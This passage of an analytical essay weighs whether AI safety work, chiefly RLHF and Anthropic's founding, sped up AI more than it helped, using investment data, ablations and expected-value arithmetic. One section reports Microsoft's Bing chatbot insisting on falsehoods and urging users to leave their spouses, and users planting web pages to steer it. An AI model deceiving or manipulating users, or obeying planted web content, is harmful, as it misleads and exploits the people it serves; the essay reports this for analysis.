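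Both ranges are for the release of ChatGPT, so a critic who quotes "8 to 16 weeks" as the harm done by RLHF is misapplying the estimate. If RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, as Habryka believes, its share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 accelerated AI by a few days. He thought this work put him among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten.

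None of these figures comes from an independent source, since Christiano led the accused team and Habryka was accusing it. Both were candid about how little they knew. Their exchange is most valuable for its intermediate steps, which other people can check.

### Why effects need not add up to 100 per cent

Early in the argument, Christiano objected more generally that if every factor affecting investment in AI got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed 100 per cent. Those factors included the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to spend and the invention of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

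Habryka tried to show that his figures passed this test. He guessed that AI investment varies by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products accounts for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. His $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which seemed fair for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano then corrected himself. It is variance that has to add up to 100 per cent, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a quantity swings. For causes that are independent of one another:

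(total swing)² = (effect 1)² + (effect 2)² + (effect 3)² + …

In his example, the total swing is $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could produce it by each pushing investment up or down by $10 billion, because the squares of independent effects add up to the square of the total (100 × 10² = 100²). The sizes of the effects themselves add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the total swing, which is possible because some causes push up while others push down.

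The correction makes Habryka's guess easier to believe. If products make investment swing by $50 billion, a $10 billion effect accounts for (10 ÷ 50)², or 4 per cent, of the variance rather than 20 per cent. If the swing is $125 billion, the share is under 1 per cent.

Even the corrected rule fails when causes depend on each other, as with two founders who would each have done nothing without the other. But a weaker version of Christiano's objection still holds. If an assessor's method valued a hundred independent causes at $50 billion each, investment would swing by $500 billion, which equals Habryka's upper estimate for 2023. A method that assigns such large effects to so many causes must contain an error.

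### Turning money into weeks

Neither man showed how he got from a percentage to a number of weeks, but there is a simple way to check. When something grows at a steady rate, a lasting increase is the same as reaching every later level early:

head start in years = ln(1 + increase) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a 5 per cent increase is written as 0.05. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending had grown 70 per cent a year since GPT-4 came out, which is a growth factor of 1.7. The computing power used to train notable models has grown faster, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1 times a year.

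| Lasting increase | Head start at 1.7 times a year (spending) | Head start at 4.1 times a year (computing power) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 5% | 4.8 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 25% | 22 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 40 weeks | 15 weeks |

The right-hand column is the better guide if an extra 5 per cent of money buys about 5 per cent more computing power, and if computing power is what limits progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some reason to think that computing power does limit progress. It measures capability by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, computing power drives progress both by training larger models and by running the experiments that lead to better algorithms.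 If the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth of task length. A two-week lead in computing power therefore becomes a two-week lead in capability, once research has caught up.

As a partial test, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly at all in method. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, though the rise slowed a little at the highest compute. They don't regard this as decisive. Their model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do so much of the research that progress no longer depends on more chips. If that happens, the table could be badly wrong.

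For a 2 to 5 per cent increase, the right-hand column shows 0.7 to 1.8 weeks, close to Christiano's one or two. To get Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, ChatGPT would have had to raise computing power at the frontier by roughly 25 to 50 per cent, and keep it there. An increase that large is not absurd, because frontier labs received only a small part of the $200–500 billion, so a few billion dollars could have made a large difference to their budgets. An assessor could also check for it, because OpenAI and Google know what they planned to spend on computing power before ChatGPT came out and what they planned a few months later.

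### What investors did after ChatGPT

An event study compares what happened after an event with what would have been expected without it. A simple before-and-after comparison of 2022 and 2023 would lead to the absurd conclusion that ChatGPT's release reduced corporate investment in AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, this investment fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023, the first full year after the release. It recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and then jumped to $582 billion in 2025.

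Hardly anyone thinks that ChatGPT discouraged investors. Investment had already dropped from $361 billion in 2021, so ChatGPT may have prevented a steeper fall. The series also counts only money that flows into AI companies through transactions such as share sales and acquisitions. It excludes what Google spends on its own data centres, and Habryka expected companies like Google to spend much of the extra money internally.

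Comparing AI with other investments removes some of the effect of a general slump. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that AI firms' share of the world's venture capital rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 61 per cent in 2025. Something evidently drew investors to AI in particular, but it could have been ChatGPT, GPT-4 or any of the better models that followed.

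An assessor should also avoid combining figures from different editions of the same source. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024. The next edition gives $170.9 billion for 2025, about five times as much, but describes the increase as "over 200%", or a little more than threefold. The most likely explanation is that the researchers revised the 2024 figure.

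ChatGPT can't have started the talks that led to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, though it may have raised the price or the amount. The investment is the most tempting evidence of acceleration because it was as much as $10 billion and news of it broke within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) had appeared in October, almost six weeks before the release. Fortune (2023) added in January that the companies had been talking for months, and that the aim, according to documents sent to investors, had been to close a deal by the end of 2022.

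The evidence to settle that question probably exists. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 that became public during Musk's lawsuit. An October 2022 version of those plans would show how much Microsoft intended to invest before anyone outside OpenAI knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) use ChatGPT's release more carefully, comparing American start-ups whose work generative AI could do with start-ups less exposed to it. After the release, the more exposed start-ups cut jobs, became more productive and moved through funding rounds faster. Venture capitalists began making smaller, more frequent investments, and more new firms appeared.

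This is better evidence than a global total, because higher interest rates would have affected both groups. But the comparison can't detect any effect that ChatGPT had on all start-ups equally. The many small investments also look unlike the money for AGI that Habryka had in mind, which counts slightly against his multiplier. However, Stanford HAI also counts 28 investments of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

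The growth of OpenAI's computing power is a more relevant measure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much OpenAI used for research and training between 2018 and 2025, and find roughly steady exponential growth. If ChatGPT had made computing power grow much faster, the curve should bend upward at the end of 2022. But a single jump of 25 or 50 per cent would be hard to see in a quantity that grows severalfold each year, so Habryka could still be right.

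A critic can also reply that the growth would have slowed without ChatGPT. Each step costs more than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the largest current training runs at about $500 million, projects $1–10 billion for the next generation, and notes that companies may cut back sharply if the revenue doesn't come. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if growth slows from about 2028, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

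If investors would have stopped paying for larger models without ChatGPT, ChatGPT sped up AI by far more than even Habryka estimated. If GPT-4 or a Google chatbot would have persuaded them to keep paying a few months later, the estimate is again a few weeks. An assessor will therefore learn more by finding out which other chatbots were nearly ready in late 2022, and how investors were reacting to them, than by measuring global investment more exactly.

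### Bing as a world without RLHF

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that it could insist on falsehoods or try to seduce them into leaving their spouses. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF in its hurry and trained the chatbot mostly on sample conversations. Habryka treated this as the missing comparison. He argued that, if the guess was right, Bing was what companies would have had without RLHF, and they couldn't have made a business out of it.

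The guess that Microsoft didn't use RLHF on Bing's chatbot rests on circumstantial evidence. The chatbot repeated itself in ways that RLHF usually removes, and a Microsoft manager who described its training in some detail mentioned fine-tuning but not RLHF. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggests instead that Microsoft may have added a version of RLHF built for an older model and found that it didn't work on the new one. If so, Bing is not an example of a lab without RLHF.

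Even if Gwern was right, Bing and ChatGPT differed in other important ways. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023), whereas ChatGPT used an older, weaker model. Bing could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to influence what it said. Bing's launch was also rushed. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which OpenAI urged Microsoft to slow down because the model needed more training.

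A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* made the most damaging point, which is that two earlier models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, didn't repeat themselves as Bing did, although neither had gone through RLHF. That suggests Microsoft did the simpler training badly. Bing's misbehaviour is therefore only weak evidence that RLHF was essential, because a rushed and badly trained chatbot would probably have misbehaved either way.

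If the report about Bing's training is accurate, Microsoft found it hard to make a well-behaved chatbot in a hurry without RLHF. This supports the narrower claim that having the method ready in 2022 probably saved OpenAI some time. But Microsoft launched anyway, so the lack of RLHF didn't stop it from competing.

Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the problem, and offered to bet that more training on examples alone would leave errors far worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft never tested this in isolation. It limited conversation length within days, and by the start of March the executive in charge was describing an update that included models trained with RLHF. The update fits the prediction, but nobody knows which change helped.

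### Removing RLHF and measuring the loss

OpenAI came close to providing a cleaner comparison. It trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained the next, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF, which trains a separate model to predict people's ratings and then trains the language model to get high scores from it. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the newer model was only modestly better.

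The comparison has two flaws. OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, including the text they learned from. The older model also depended on human ratings, so some people in the discussion would call its training a form of RLHF too. The difference between the models therefore shows what the final step added, not what human feedback as a whole contributed. An accuser has to decide whether the charge is about the final step or about human feedback as a whole.

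Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. As another commenter pointed out, a company with a reputation to protect cares a great deal about the worst answers hostile users can provoke, and ordinary tests barely cover those.

Later work makes RLHF look more replaceable than Habryka thought. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities trained a model, LIMA, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. Human judges found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65 per cent of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent. LIMA started from a different underlying model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, and it didn't test how a chatbot handles millions of users trying to make it misbehave. The same year, a Stanford team published direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate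 reward model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which learned to reason largely by practising on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Christiano can cite LIMA to support his view that good examples would have been nearly enough. The other two methods are weaker evidence for it, since they came later and their inventors knew about RLHF. These methods may show how OpenAI's work sped up other people's.

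True ablations are more common for other parts of AI. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. At the growth rate of 4.1 times a year, a twofold saving is worth about 26 weeks, but only if nobody else would have found the improvement.

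Multiplying the separately measured savings together gave a 21.7-fold saving, but testing all the improvements at once showed only a 7.9-fold saving, because their effects partly overlap. An assessor who attributed the separately measured effect to each inventor would therefore overstate the total nearly threefold.

Model size matters too. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the researchers raised the performance target, and they estimate about 77 times for the larger training runs of 2017. An ablation on a small model can therefore badly understate how much a technique helps a frontier lab. For most of the smaller improvements, though, size made little difference.

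Ablations can't show how long other labs would have gone without a technique. One rough guide is how closely rivals follow one another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best private ones. But the followers can study the leaders' products and papers, and they might take much longer to invent the same things alone.

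### Following a citation

People who worry about interpretability research often point out that engineers cite it when they build better models. One trail is unusually clear.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. That December, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and their colleagues introduced H3, a design meant to handle long texts with less computation than a transformer. They cited the Anthropic work and borrowed a test from it, in which a model must recall what followed a particular marker. Earlier designs of the same family did badly on this test, and the team built H3 to do better.

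The team explained what they took from the interpretability research and how it affected their design. This explanation is good evidence of use, much stronger than an ordinary citation, which may be only a courtesy.

The induction-head test used by Fu and his colleagues is poor evidence that they needed Anthropic's work, because they also used a second test, associative recall. That test measures much the same ability, and other researchers had used it for years before anyone described induction heads. If Anthropic had published nothing, Fu and his colleagues would probably have found the same weakness with the older test. Their notes might show which test revealed it first, and how long they had been stuck before they read about induction heads.

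Even a necessary citation would establish only one link in the causal chain. The accuser would still have to show that a frontier lab adopted the design and reached some level of capability sooner as a result. A lack of citations doesn't rule out that the research sped up capabilities either, because companies that keep their methods secret can use research without citing it.

### Harms that weeks can't measure

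Habryka also worried that if Microsoft and Google both bet heavily on AI, regulation would become much harder, and he expected both to be less careful than the labs then in the lead. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors. An assessor could test this by comparing what the two companies told legislators before and after ChatGPT, and by counting how many companies were training frontier models each year. Counting all AI start-ups would be a poor substitute, since most only use other people's models.

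Testing the argument that safety research helps reckless labs, by giving cautious ones more safeguards to adopt, also requires a different measure: which labs are in the lead. The argument could be true even if the research didn't make any AI capability arrive sooner. Even a small lead could grow, because better models attract more money and help to build their successors.

Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department was about what the department could do with Anthropic's models. It led to the company's designation as a supply chain risk and kept federal contractors from using its products. The dispute shows that a company can lose customers by being cautious, but it doesn't support the argument, because no new safety technique caused it.

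A proper test would start with a list of safeguards and the date on which researchers published each one. For every frontier lab, the assessor would then need:

- the date on which it adopted the safeguard, if it did
- the staff time and computing power that the safeguard used
- any release that it delayed, and by how long
- its position on independent tests of capability before and after
- the money it raised and the customers it won or lost over the next year or two

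If the argument is right, labs that adopt a safeguard should fall behind those that don't, and fall further behind when the safeguard is expensive. They shouldn't fall behind when a law forces every lab to adopt it. Labs also differ in talent and money, so the assessor should compare each lab with its own earlier record as well as with its rivals. Independent testers already publish capability scores, but most of the other figures are internal to the companies, and the labs that skipped a safeguard have the least reason to release them.

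## Weighing the benefits against the harm

Suppose an accuser has shown, with independent evidence for each causal step, that a safety project made powerful AI arrive eight weeks sooner. This doesn't settle whether the project was net-negative, because it may also have produced a safeguard as useful as twelve extra weeks of preparation.

Even long accusations leave out the benefits. The forum essay that calls Anthropic's leading researchers moderate accelerationists warns readers that it isn't a balanced analysis. It skips the details of Anthropic's safety research, which it treats as nearly worthless, and omits other good things people there have done, on the grounds that the acceleration was too large for anything to make up for it. That could be true, but it is a claim that the harm outweighs the benefits, and readers can't check it without an account of those benefits.

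### Adding up the effects

An assessor can estimate a net effect in six steps:

1. List every effect that either side claims.
2. Remove effects that appear twice under different names.
3. Give each effect a range as well as a best estimate.
4. Convert them all to one unit.
5. Add them up.
6. Report which assumption, if changed, would reverse the result.

In an invented case, Omar's charity pays for a public test of how well AI agents handle long computer tasks. Critics say that companies practised on the test and built better agents sooner, that those agents attracted investment, and that the publicity drew engineers to the labs. Supporters say that the test exposed a dangerous flaw, that companies prevented accidents by fixing it, and that officials wrote the test into a safety law.

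Some of these are the same effect, so only four are distinct. If the estimate for better agents covers the full amount by which they sped up the arrival of powerful AI, it already includes any speedup from the investors' money. Exposing the flaw, fixing it and preventing accidents are three stages of one benefit.

The unit for both benefits and harms is the week-equivalent, the value of one extra week to prepare before AI becomes dangerous. Speeding AI up by a week does one week-equivalent of harm. A safeguard provides four week-equivalents of benefit if it reduces the danger as much as four extra weeks would.

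| Effect of the test | Best estimate | Range with a two-in-three chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build better agents sooner | −7 | −11 to −3 |
| Publicity changes who works at the labs | −1 | −5 to 3 |
| Companies fix a dangerous flaw | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Officials use the test in a law | 2 | −2 to 6 |
| Total | −2 | −10 to 6 |

The best estimates simply add up, but the ranges don't. Each extends one standard deviation, or 4 weeks, either side of the estimate, and independent errors combine through their squares, as independent influences on investment do:

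√(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8

If the possible totals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then:

chance that the action was net-negative = Φ(−mean ÷ standard deviation) = Φ(2 ÷ 8) = 60%

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

If the companies opened their records and each range narrowed to one week either side of its unchanged best estimate, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 8 to 2. That added precision alone would raise the chance that the test was net-negative to 84 per cent.

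New evidence would normally change the best estimates too, and the assessor can't know in advance which way. An assessor who expects more research to raise the figure to 84 per cent should already have raised it.

The four errors may not be independent. If someone else was about to publish a similar test, all four effects are smaller than the table shows. Errors in the estimates of harm and benefit would then partly cancel, so the 8-week figure would overstate the uncertainty.

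A probability also leaves out the size of the gain or loss. A project with a 60 per cent chance of losing one week and a 40 per cent chance of gaining ten is probably net-negative, yet such projects gain 3.4 weeks on average. A funder deciding whether to support more projects like it should look at the average, while somebody accusing one past project of net harm needs the probability.

### What a lost week is worth

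The assessor needed an exchange rate to express the benefits of fixing the flaw and of the law in weeks of preparation. Suppose fixing the flaw cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points, the law cut it by 0.04, and each lost week of preparation raised it by 0.02. Dividing the benefits by 0.02 gives the 4 and 2 weeks in the table, but a different exchange rate could change the verdict.

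| Danger added by one lost week | Benefits | Harms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks better |
| 0.015 points | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | none |
| 0.02 points | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks worse |
| 0.04 points | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 5 weeks worse |

Omar's test did net harm if an extra week of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.015 percentage points, which is about 0.8 points for an extra year. This conditional statement is the most useful thing an assessor could publish about the test, because it lets readers who disagree about the value of time draw their own conclusions.

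The rate probably changes as AI improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Karnofsky similarly told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown ten or twenty years ago would have been worth less because people were doing so little with the time.

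Both men work for Anthropic, and a low price on early weeks makes the company's early years look cheap. But the argument is awkward for the company too. An action that brings every future model forward by a week mostly costs a week from the early period, since researchers still have just as long with each later generation. An action that shortens the gap between today's models and dangerous ones costs a week of the valuable kind. So if Amodei is right, whatever Anthropic did to speed up AI in 2023 was fairly cheap, and anything it does now to help AI build better AI is expensive. (Early weeks weren't worthless, since legislatures need time however good the models are.)

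### The case against Anthropic

To apply the procedure to Anthropic, we define the action as founding the company in 2021 and running it as a frontier lab until the end of 2026. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Without Anthropic, they might well have kept building AI at OpenAI or another lab.

This definition excludes one of the largest items in the forum essay, which is any harm done by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei and several other co-founders helped to develop those language models at OpenAI, so that harm would have happened without Anthropic. The remaining charge is that the founders then built a competitor. The essay lists abilities that Anthropic's models had before OpenAI's, including a rough ability to operate a web browser on their own, which they had in October 2024.

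Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic that same month to help train models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned around August 2026, partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, describes the company's leaders and staff as sincere altruists. It argues that the trouble starts with their altruism, because people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They then find it easier to give up safety principles that would slow it down.

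Zarkesh makes two main charges against Anthropic and gives no figures for either. The first is that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese companies models to imitate through distillation (training one model on another's answers), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The second, which worries Zarkesh more, is that Anthropic's dogmatic and hawkish attitude to its competitors and to China has hampered cooperation and so made the race harder to control.

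Older records support part of the letter's account of how Anthropic's aims changed. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* recalled an employee explaining that the company wanted to be near the front of the field, so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front. By November 2026, Amodei was arguing that Anthropic's strategy works best when the company leads.

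### What an insider knows

Unlike outsiders, Zarkesh could observe how good a reason Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind, and the bar seemed disturbingly high. Zarkesh also had a motive to conclude otherwise, since this conclusion implies that work Zarkesh was proud of may have made the world worse.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, supports one of the charges and weakens another. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he describes what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would have to later, and CTech quotes him describing its staff as "locked in a race". He had been there for only four months, and by leaving before six he gave up his Anthropic shares. This suggests he meant what he said, though he still owns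 shares in OpenAI.

Neither Coxon nor Zarkesh had special insight into what would have happened without Anthropic, because that depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done. Zarkesh became much more convinced after leaving, through hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, so the letter partly reflects outsiders' views. It also isn't fully independent of Coxon, whose criticisms were already famous.

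The dates also limit the testimony. Zarkesh joined Anthropic more than three years after its founding and left before it announced the recent sacrifices that the letter credits. These were giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks, and moving researchers to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the latest move involves more than 100 staff, but that figure comes from Amodei. A critic's praise is normally good evidence, but here it shows only that Zarkesh believed the announcements.

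People who leave a company are also more likely to have had doubts about it than those who stay. An assessor should therefore discount both criticism from former employees and enthusiasm from current ones.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rests his defence on what he calls a race to the top. He says the founders believed that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, which is the right counterfactual to consider. He expected rivals to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic published, and to copy its responsible practices because talented people prefer to work at responsible companies. He also expected detailed analyses of the risks to help the public oversee the industry.

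Amodei tries to speed up rivals' adoption of Anthropic's practices. When a recruit joins because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. An assessor could test this by comparing the dates of the recruits' messages with the dates on which rivals changed their policies. Amodei concedes that the strategy involves a tension, because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

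Rivals have followed Anthropic at least twice. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and other leading companies then released their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Three years later, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman then wrote that OpenAI would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

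It is harder to say whether this made anyone safer. Copying a policy commits a company to little if it can rewrite the policy later. Obsolete found that by May 2025 Anthropic had dropped part of its original promise, which was to define detailed warning signs for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. The forum essay counts the spread of these policies as a harm, because they gave companies a way to put off stricter outside rules. Since the same event has been counted as both a benefit and a harm, the assessor should enter it once and ask whether governments would have passed tougher laws if the companies had promised nothing.

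Altman's promise about evaluators is ambiguous for a different reason. A defender can say that OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead, while a critic can say that OpenAI was never as careless as Anthropic supposed, so the world had less need of a careful company in front. We would expect the promise under either explanation, so it barely favours one over the other. If OpenAI had drawn up a plan for outside evaluators before Amodei's essay, that would favour the critic.

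The company's policy work is also hard to score. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is moving far faster than political institutions, and he has since proposed a law with mandatory testing and limits on speed. But the forum essay points out that Anthropic opposed parts of California's safety bill SB 1047, including penalties for companies that had not yet caused any harm, and supported it only weakly after legislators amended it.

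Karnofsky's examples of safety research in the 80,000 Hours interview include classifiers that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The value of such work can depend on how many labs adopt it. Karnofsky imagines ten companies with equally good models. If three make their models impossible to steal, a hostile government steals from one of the other seven, and the three have achieved almost nothing. But if three protect their models from sabotage instead, the world has three models it can trust.

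### Marking the entries

Some apparent benefits are reductions in the harm. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for research instead of releasing it. That was real restraint, but Claude would not have existed without Anthropic. The decision reduces the company's acceleration of AI, and an assessor who also counts it as a benefit has counted it twice. The same applies to the delayed training run, unless rivals delay theirs in response.

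Critics can also mistake the lost benefit of a broken promise for a net harm. Zarkesh objects that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Anthropic also reversed a plan to stop offering some customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data. These retreats reduce the benefit of the original policies. They leave the world worse than it would have been without Anthropic only if somebody relied on the promises, or if rivals took the retreats as permission to weaken their own commitments.

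In the table below, "documented" means outsiders can check a record, "inferred" means the entry follows from documented facts and a plausible assumption, and "asserted" means the entry rests on somebody's word.

| Claimed effect | Did it happen? | Did it change the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic built and sold frontier models | Documented | Inferred, since its chief executive agrees that being ahead speeds up the field |
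| Chinese companies imitated its models | Asserted | Asserted |
| It pushed rivals towards self-improving AI | Asserted | Asserted |
| Its distrust of others hampered cooperation | Asserted, with two former employees describing the distrust | Asserted |
| Rivals published similar safety policies | Documented | Asserted, and critics dispute the direction |
| OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators | Documented | Inferred, if OpenAI keeps the promise |
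| It published safety research | Documented | Inferred where other labs use it |
| It campaigned for laws and warned the public | Documented | Asserted |
| It moved more than 100 staff to safety work | Asserted | Inferred |

The benefits have more "documented" entries than the harms, partly because a company announces its safety policies but has no reason to announce that it frightened a competitor into going faster. Evidence of that would be in the competitor's files.

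### Which assumptions change the sign

No one has put a defensible range on any of these entries, so a total would be guesswork. But we can work out how large the benefits would have to be to offset the harm. Suppose Anthropic brought powerful AI forward by 10 weeks, and each lost week adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The benefits would then have to cut that chance by 0.2 points. With 26 weeks and 0.1 points per week, they would have to cut it by 2.6 points. Better habits at rival labs might achieve the smaller reduction, but the larger one is a lot to expect from policies that companies can rewrite.

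Karnofsky thinks the acceleration was small. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, he guesses that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He points out that he isn't neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president.

Karnofsky's guess is also about leaving the race in 2025. Wiblin suggested to him that when Anthropic began, there were only a few serious labs, all with worried leaders, so restraint by one might have encouraged the others. Karnofsky agreed that this had some merit but still expected only a moderate slowdown. An argument against closing Anthropic today therefore doesn't rebut criticism of founding it in 2021. Zarkesh also separates the two questions, doubting the company's record but believing that it is now in an extraordinary position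 to do good.

Whether the net effect is negative also depends on how careless the leading companies would have been without Anthropic. Its staff are poorly placed to judge this because, as Zarkesh argues, the better they think of their competitors, the harder it becomes to justify their own work. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls the company's logic circular and unfalsifiable, and quotes its warning that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". "Unfalsifiable" seems too strong, because the warning implies that careless rivals would keep going if Anthropic slowed down, which could turn out to be false.

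The charge that Anthropic made cooperation between labs less likely could outweigh everything else. If the labs could have agreed to slow down for a year, and Anthropic's distrust made that 10 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is about five weeks of slowdown. But this charge has the least support. The accuser would need to name an agreement that other labs were ready to make and that Anthropic obstructed. Amodei's public calls for the labs to coordinate also count against the charge.

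Anthropic very probably made AI advance faster, and it probably improved safety practices at other labs. Which effect was larger depends on how many weeks sooner AI advanced, how valuable those weeks would have been, and how Anthropic's rivals would have behaved without it. The evidence doesn't justify a confident verdict either way.

### When the long run swamps everything else

So far we have assumed that the effects we can name are the ones that matter. Karnofsky gave a reason to doubt this on 80,000 Hours, when Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined safety project could be 60 per cent likely to help. Karnofsky said the odds of doing good are worse than 51 to 49. He expected them to approach "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as we learn of more considerations.

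He was thinking of effects over billions of years. Research that keeps AI under human control might save humanity, or it might leave unsophisticated humans in charge for ever when AI would have governed better. It might also help someone crueller than any AI to seize power. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* puts his view as a 49 per cent chance that he is making things worse, which is slightly more favourable than what he said. It adds that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

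This objection would weaken the verdict on Omar's test. Suppose the unknown long-run effects have a standard deviation of 80 weeks and are as likely to be good as bad. Adding them to the effects in the table lowers the chance that the test was net-negative from 60 per cent to 51. Opening the companies' records would no longer help. It would narrow the uncertainty about the known effects from 8 weeks to 2, but the chance would stay at 51 per cent because the records describe only a tiny part of the total.

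The best estimate is still −2, because the unknown effects cancel on average, so a funder should still prefer not to pay for the test. Karnofsky seems to reason this way, since he works on AI safety despite the odds. He also thinks doubling all safety work would be more likely to do good than any one project. If 10,000 equal and unrelated projects each had a 51 per cent chance of doing good, the chance that most of them did good would be about 98 per cent. With 100 projects it would be only 54 per cent, and real safety projects are neither equal nor unrelated.

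A more radical sceptic would reject the assumption that the unknown effects cancel out. If we have no idea what direction they take overall, we have no more reason to estimate their average at zero than at 50 weeks in either direction. Then the total has no best estimate, and nobody can say whether any action was net-negative.

An assessor can respond by making a narrower claim. Evidence can support the claim that Omar's test probably did net harm up to the end of 2030, counting its effects on the speed of AI, on safety at other labs and on the law, whatever happens after that. Karnofsky agreed that odds of 60 to 40 become more reasonable as the scope gets smaller. He also observed that the odds of mosquito nets doing more good than harm would be close to 50–50 if we counted their effects on every future generation. Most people are still willing to say that mosquito nets do good, meaning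 that they save children from malaria.

A limited verdict doesn't cover all effects, so the assessor has to state its limits each time. Choosing the effects and the period before adding anything up also matters, because otherwise the assessor can easily pick the date that gives the preferred answer. Someone who cares only about the very long run may find the result uninteresting. But if they dismiss the charge that Anthropic did net harm on the grounds that the future is unknowable, they can't claim that it did net good either.

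## Deciding how much proof to require

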